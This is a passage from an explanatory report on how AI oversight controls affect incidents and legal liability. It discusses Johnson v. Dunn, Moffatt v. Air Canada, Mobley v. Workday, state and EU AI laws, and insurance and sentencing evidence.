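| Estimated total (*a·b* / *m*) | 100 | 50 |

The estimate correctly shows that incidents halved, although monitoring found twice as many. It is reliable only if monitoring and customers detect incidents independently. Both probably notice the most obvious faults, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method also can't count incidents that neither could ever notice, such as a screening tool wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant when no one suspects a mistake. The estimate is also quite uncertain with lists this short, but it is still better than treating the log as complete.

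### What research inside companies has covered

Academic researchers studying AI oversight have mostly examined other questions. In August 2026, Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025 on how people in industry practice responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, privacy, safety and related aims. The most common methods were interviews (106 papers), surveys (28) and workshops (26). Only two papers reported controlled experiments.

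Early interview studies found that staff often tested for bias only after a public scandal or because one employee cared about it. In one study, an organization told employees to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist roles, routine tests and standard documents. Some companies now count good documentation toward employees' performance targets.

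These changes are evidence that controls exist and that more people follow them. But an interviewee who says their company now tests every model for bias can't say how many unfair decisions the tests prevented. People who volunteer for such interviews may also work for companies that take the subject more seriously than most.

The review counted two experiments, but it covered people who work in industry and left out research that dealt only with ordinary users or online workers. Many experiments on human review would not have qualified. The review also concentrates on people who develop AI, while most companies buy it. About 80% of the papers included participants from the United States, and only nine included participants from Asia.

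Deng and colleagues recommend that researchers evaluate measures within companies' real workflows, including over long periods, rather than only list known problems. A large corporate group would be a good place to start. A group with 40 subsidiaries, for example, could first install the same monitoring in all of them, so that they detect incidents at the same rate. It could then introduce owners, a committee and incident reviews in 20 randomly chosen subsidiaries this year and in the other 20 next year.

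If the subsidiaries without the new oversight average ten serious incidents each and the oversight prevents 30% of incidents, the two groups would have about 200 and 140 incidents. If incidents occurred independently, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. But subsidiaries differ, and one fault can cause several incidents, so the parent company should also compare each subsidiary with its own record from the year before. People who do not know which subsidiaries have the new oversight should decide which incidents are serious, because a new committee could otherwise change how staff label incidents without preventing any.

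## Whether controls reduce legal liability

A company may adopt AI controls for legal protection even if nobody can show that they reduce incidents. The controls may prevent a violation. If one happens anyway, they may excuse the company or reduce the penalty. But records of the controls may also help the other side in a legal case prove that the company knew about the risk.

These effects can offset one another. Suppose a company commits 40 violations a year, 10% of them lead to a claim, claimants win half the time, and the average payment is $100,000. Claims then cost the company $200,000 a year. It introduces a control whose records raise the claimants' success rate to 70%, but judges give it credit for having the control and cut the average payment to $80,000. The yearly cost falls to about $134,000 if the control prevents 40% of violations, but rises slightly, to about $202,000, if it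 prevents only 10%.

How much a control protects a company from liability depends on what the other side must prove. A good policy is strong evidence against a charge of bad faith, but it offers weaker protection under a rule that holds the company liable for the result regardless of intent.

### Invented citations in Johnson v. Dunn

In Johnson v. Dunn, a law firm's AI policy helped the firm but counted against its lawyers. The firm, Butler Snow, was defending Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system, in a lawsuit brought by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. In May 2025 it filed two motions containing five false citations, according to the *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. One citation was to a supposed 2021 ruling on the timing of a deposition, but the only case of that name that Johnson's lawyers and the judge could find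 was a 1939 decision about a traffic offense.

Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added the results to the drafts without checking them. William Cranford, who wrote and filed the motions, checked Reeves's changes for typing errors but did not look up the cases, because he normally trusted citations from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, did not read the first motion and approved the second after a quick scan. Neither Cranford nor Lunsford knew that Reeves had used AI.

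Butler Snow had warned all its lawyers in June 2023 that a language model's output could look well researched and be entirely wrong. Lawyers who wanted to use such a tool for legal research needed written permission from a practice group leader and had to check the results by traditional methods. Lunsford, a practice group leader, had never received a request. His group may not have used ChatGPT for research, or some lawyers may have used it without asking. The policy also relied on lawyers to comply. After the incident, the firm promised to check every citation before filing, which would catch false ones even if a lawyer hadn't disclosed using AI.

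Federal Rule 11 normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances. The motions in this case were about the exchange of evidence, which Rule 11 does not cover, so Judge Anna Manasco relied on the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. Using that power requires bad faith or something equivalent.

By that standard, the firm's controls protected it from sanction. Manasco found that Butler Snow had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct and had strengthened its precautions afterward. The firm also paid for an outside investigation, in which 28 Morgan Lewis lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings and found no other invented ones. That result helped persuade Manasco not to suspend the three lawyers from practicing in her district.

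The firm's warnings strengthened the case against Reeves. The judge found that he had "blown through all of his firm's internal controls" and treated this as recklessness so extreme that it amounted to bad faith. She faulted Cranford and Lunsford mainly for failing to check motions that carried their names. But when she chose the penalty, she noted that all three had benefited from the firm's warnings and controls.

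Judge Manasco publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their pending cases. Courts had often fined lawyers between $500 and $5,000 in earlier cases, and she reasoned that if fines worked, there would not be so many such cases. She released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions but who had not worked on them.

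The case only weakly supports the idea that a good policy protects a firm. If these had been ordinary motions, Rule 11 would have made Butler Snow jointly responsible unless the judge found exceptional circumstances, and the firm accepted that she could sanction it. The policy also failed to prevent the violation, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the tribunal asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. Jake Moffatt visited the airline's website in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him a refund.

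In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, rejecting its argument that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

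The airline provided no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether evidence of regular testing, or of a guardrail that compared answers with the fare rules, would have changed the outcome. Such evidence would have been relevant, because the claim depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. But if the airline had proved that it tested the chatbot, it would also have had to explain why the tests missed a basic question about refunds.

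The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI, because Moffatt consulted it before the release of ChatGPT. But the tribunal's reasoning would apply at least as well to a language model. A warning to "check important information" might help a company a little more than Air Canada's link did, though it probably would not be enough, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check what the chatbot told them.

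### Hiring software in Mobley v. Workday

Responsibility is harder to assign when a vendor's software helps hundreds of employers choose among applicants. In Mobley v. Workday, applicants allege that Workday's AI features discriminated against them. In 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily approved a nationwide group of applicants for Derek Mobley's age discrimination claim against Workday. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday speculated that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but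 the court held that its size was no reason not to notify them. The ruling was not a finding of discrimination, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the standard at this stage is low.

Workday lost several further arguments in 2026. In March, Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, but dismissed some other claims (HR Dive). In June, she allowed claims under California law to proceed even for people outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and controls its tools from its headquarters there (HR Dive). In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

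On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each employer chooses and configures the features, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most members of the group. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and almost 500 that did not. That comparison is weak evidence about discrimination, because most job applications fail at any employer, and the software could still have changed how often they fail. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

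No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminated. If Workday persuades the judge that employers made the decisions, applicants may sue the employers. An employer could cite its recruiters' review as a defense, but discrimination claims based on unequal results do not require proof of intent. The review would help mainly if it had changed those results, and in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, human review often changed results very little.

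The case has also tested whether a company's controls can be used as evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris, describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its attorneys had curated the data. Companies therefore have a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, but they generally cannot present favorable results in their defense while keeping the related data secret.

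### Laws that give controls legal weight

Some lawmakers and regulators have decided in advance how much a control should count. The table shows five examples.

| Rule | What a control can do for the company | Main limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas's AI act | Support a defense if the company discovers its own violation | Applies only to actions under that act | In force since January 1, 2026 |
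| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Keep some chatbots outside the act | Following a framework is no defense | Takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a court case has held up enforcement |
| California's employment rules | Serve as evidence in a discrimination case | Bad results can count against the employer | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| US Justice Department guidance | Influence charges and penalties | Covers criminal cases and leaves prosecutors wide discretion | AI questions added in September 2024 |
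| EU AI Act | Reduce a fine | The controls are themselves compulsory | Main deployer duties postponed to December 2027 or later |

A company can use Texas's defense if it discovers a violation through testing, through feedback, or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Adopting the framework is not enough if the company never finds the violation. The act also mainly targets intentional misuse, such as deploying AI to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. An employer that discriminates through carelessness therefore faces little risk under the act, but the defense would not help it against a federal discrimination claim.

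Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required reasonable care, annual impact assessments and risk management programs, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It would also have given a defense to companies that followed a recognized framework and fixed violations they had found themselves. Legislators replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that following NIST's framework can still be a defense, but the replacement act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains no such provision. Under the new act, compliance does not excuse a violation of any other law, and neither does the fact that software influenced the decision. According to Mills, a similar rule for discrimination claims took effect in Connecticut in October.

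Controls still have some legal value in Colorado. An acceptable-use policy that forbids using a general chatbot's output for decisions on matters such as jobs or loans can help keep the chatbot outside the act. But the exemption doesn't apply if anyone configures or intends the chatbot for such decisions, so a company whose recruiters use it to rank applicants would probably lose the exemption.

The act also lets people request human review of an unfavorable decision if the review is commercially reasonable, and it is unusually specific about what the review requires. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the AI's output. They must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the AI's recommendation. A lender whose reviewers had 84 seconds for each case, as in the earlier insurance example, would struggle to meet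 that standard.

Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take them to court. They can lose this chance if they broke the act knowingly or repeatedly, so an incident log could count against them if it shows that managers knew of a violation and ignored it. A company cannot use a contract to make its vendor pay damages for the company's own discrimination, but it may buy insurance.

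Enforcement may be delayed because the AI company xAI is challenging the law. According to LawFuel, a court has suspended enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. That ruling depends on the state finishing its rules. Mills described enforcement as still suspended in October. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects that this promise is not binding (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

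Under California's employment rules, courts can consider evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, when they decide a discrimination claim. Relevant factors include the quality, scope, date and results of the tests, and the employer's response. If an employer tests a hiring tool, finds an impact ratio of 0.7 for women and keeps using the tool unchanged, the test shows that the employer knew about the gap. An audit published under New York's Local Law 144 could have the same effect. But applicants can also cite an employer's failure to test, so the safer course is to test regularly and act on the results.

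A separate California law, Senate Bill 813, creates a voluntary system for independent checks of AI models, starting January 1, 2027. According to Plural Policy's summary, an earlier version would have made courts presume in some injury and property cases that certified developers had taken reasonable care. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, does not mention this protection in its summary of the final version.

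Under US Justice Department guidance, prosecutors evaluate a company's compliance program when they decide whether to bring criminal charges and what penalty to seek. They ask whether the program is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Since September 2024, they have also asked how the company manages the risks of AI, including how it monitors its AI tools and what human decisions it compares them with. A company with only a written policy could not answer these questions well.

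The EU AI Act makes several controls compulsory for deployers of high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with authority to act, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

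These duties were due to start in August 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions the political agreement in May to delay the act. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. A deployer that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies have a lower limit. Authorities must consider the company's technical and organizational measures when setting the fine. Good controls may therefore reduce a fine, but the act does not guarantee a particular reduction.

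### Directors' duty to oversee risk

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee serious risks. They must prove bad faith, for example by showing that the board made no attempt to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored warnings. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), Delaware's supreme court let a case proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, which had no board-level system for monitoring food safety before its contaminated products killed three people.

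Regular reports on AI incidents would help directors show that they had a reporting system. But the reports could be used against them if they read that an AI agent had no spending limit, did nothing about it, and the agent emptied an account three months later. Bad faith is hard to prove, so directors rarely lose lawsuits over poor oversight, and no Delaware court appears to have held directors liable in a case involving AI.

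### What insurers exclude and require

Insurance pays for some of the liability that controls do not prevent, but insurers have begun to exclude claims related to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. One version excludes claims for injury, property damage and advertising harms such as defamation, and a narrower one excludes only the advertising harms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion, for almost any claim connected with AI, to use in policies that cover directors' liability and professional mistakes.

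These clauses are optional, so a company has to read its own policies to see whether they include one, and should check which policy would cover each kind of loss. General liability insurance would usually not pay for a case like Moffatt's, even without an AI exclusion, because the passenger lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. Insurance for professional mistakes might cover it.

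Some insurers sell separate AI cover and require tests first. Armilla, which began offering such a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025, assesses a model before insuring it and covers losses if the model's performance later deteriorates. For example, the policy might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. It would not necessarily cover the 5% of answers that were wrong at the start, although those errors could also lead to claims against the company.

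A company that exaggerates its controls can lose its insurance. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the company had claimed to require a second proof of identity for logins but did so only for its firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy after the manufacturer had suffered a ransomware attack. An applicant that says people review all its AI output could also lose its insurance if its logs show that they review only 60%.

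### Evidence on claims, fines and settlements

No published study appears to compare AI-related claims, fines or settlements at similar companies with and without controls. The legal evidence consists of rules and individual cases, which show that controls can affect liability, but not how often they do or how much money they save.

Under the US federal criminal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which are not specific to AI, a company starts with a culpability score of five, and an effective compliance program can reduce it by three. With no other adjustments, a base fine of $1 million leads to a fine range of $1 million to $2 million without the reduction and $400,000 to $800,000 with it.

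Companies almost never receive this reduction. In a 2022 review, the US Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of 4,946 organizations sentenced since 1992 had received it. Compliance programs may still be useful, because companies with good ones may commit fewer crimes or persuade prosecutors not to charge them, and so never be sentenced. But these figures are a poor basis for promising a board that a program will reduce a future fine.

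Private settlements are even harder to study because companies often keep the terms secret. Insurers could compare claims from policyholders with different controls, but they would first need to verify those controls, because applicants have a reason to overstate them.

Colorado will publish a little of the missing information. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought under the new act, how many companies received time to fix a violation, and how many failed to fix it. The numbers may be small, since the state has budgeted $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time employee for the act in its 2026–27 fiscal year. The attorney general need not report which controls the companies had, and the reporting requirement expires at the start of 2030.
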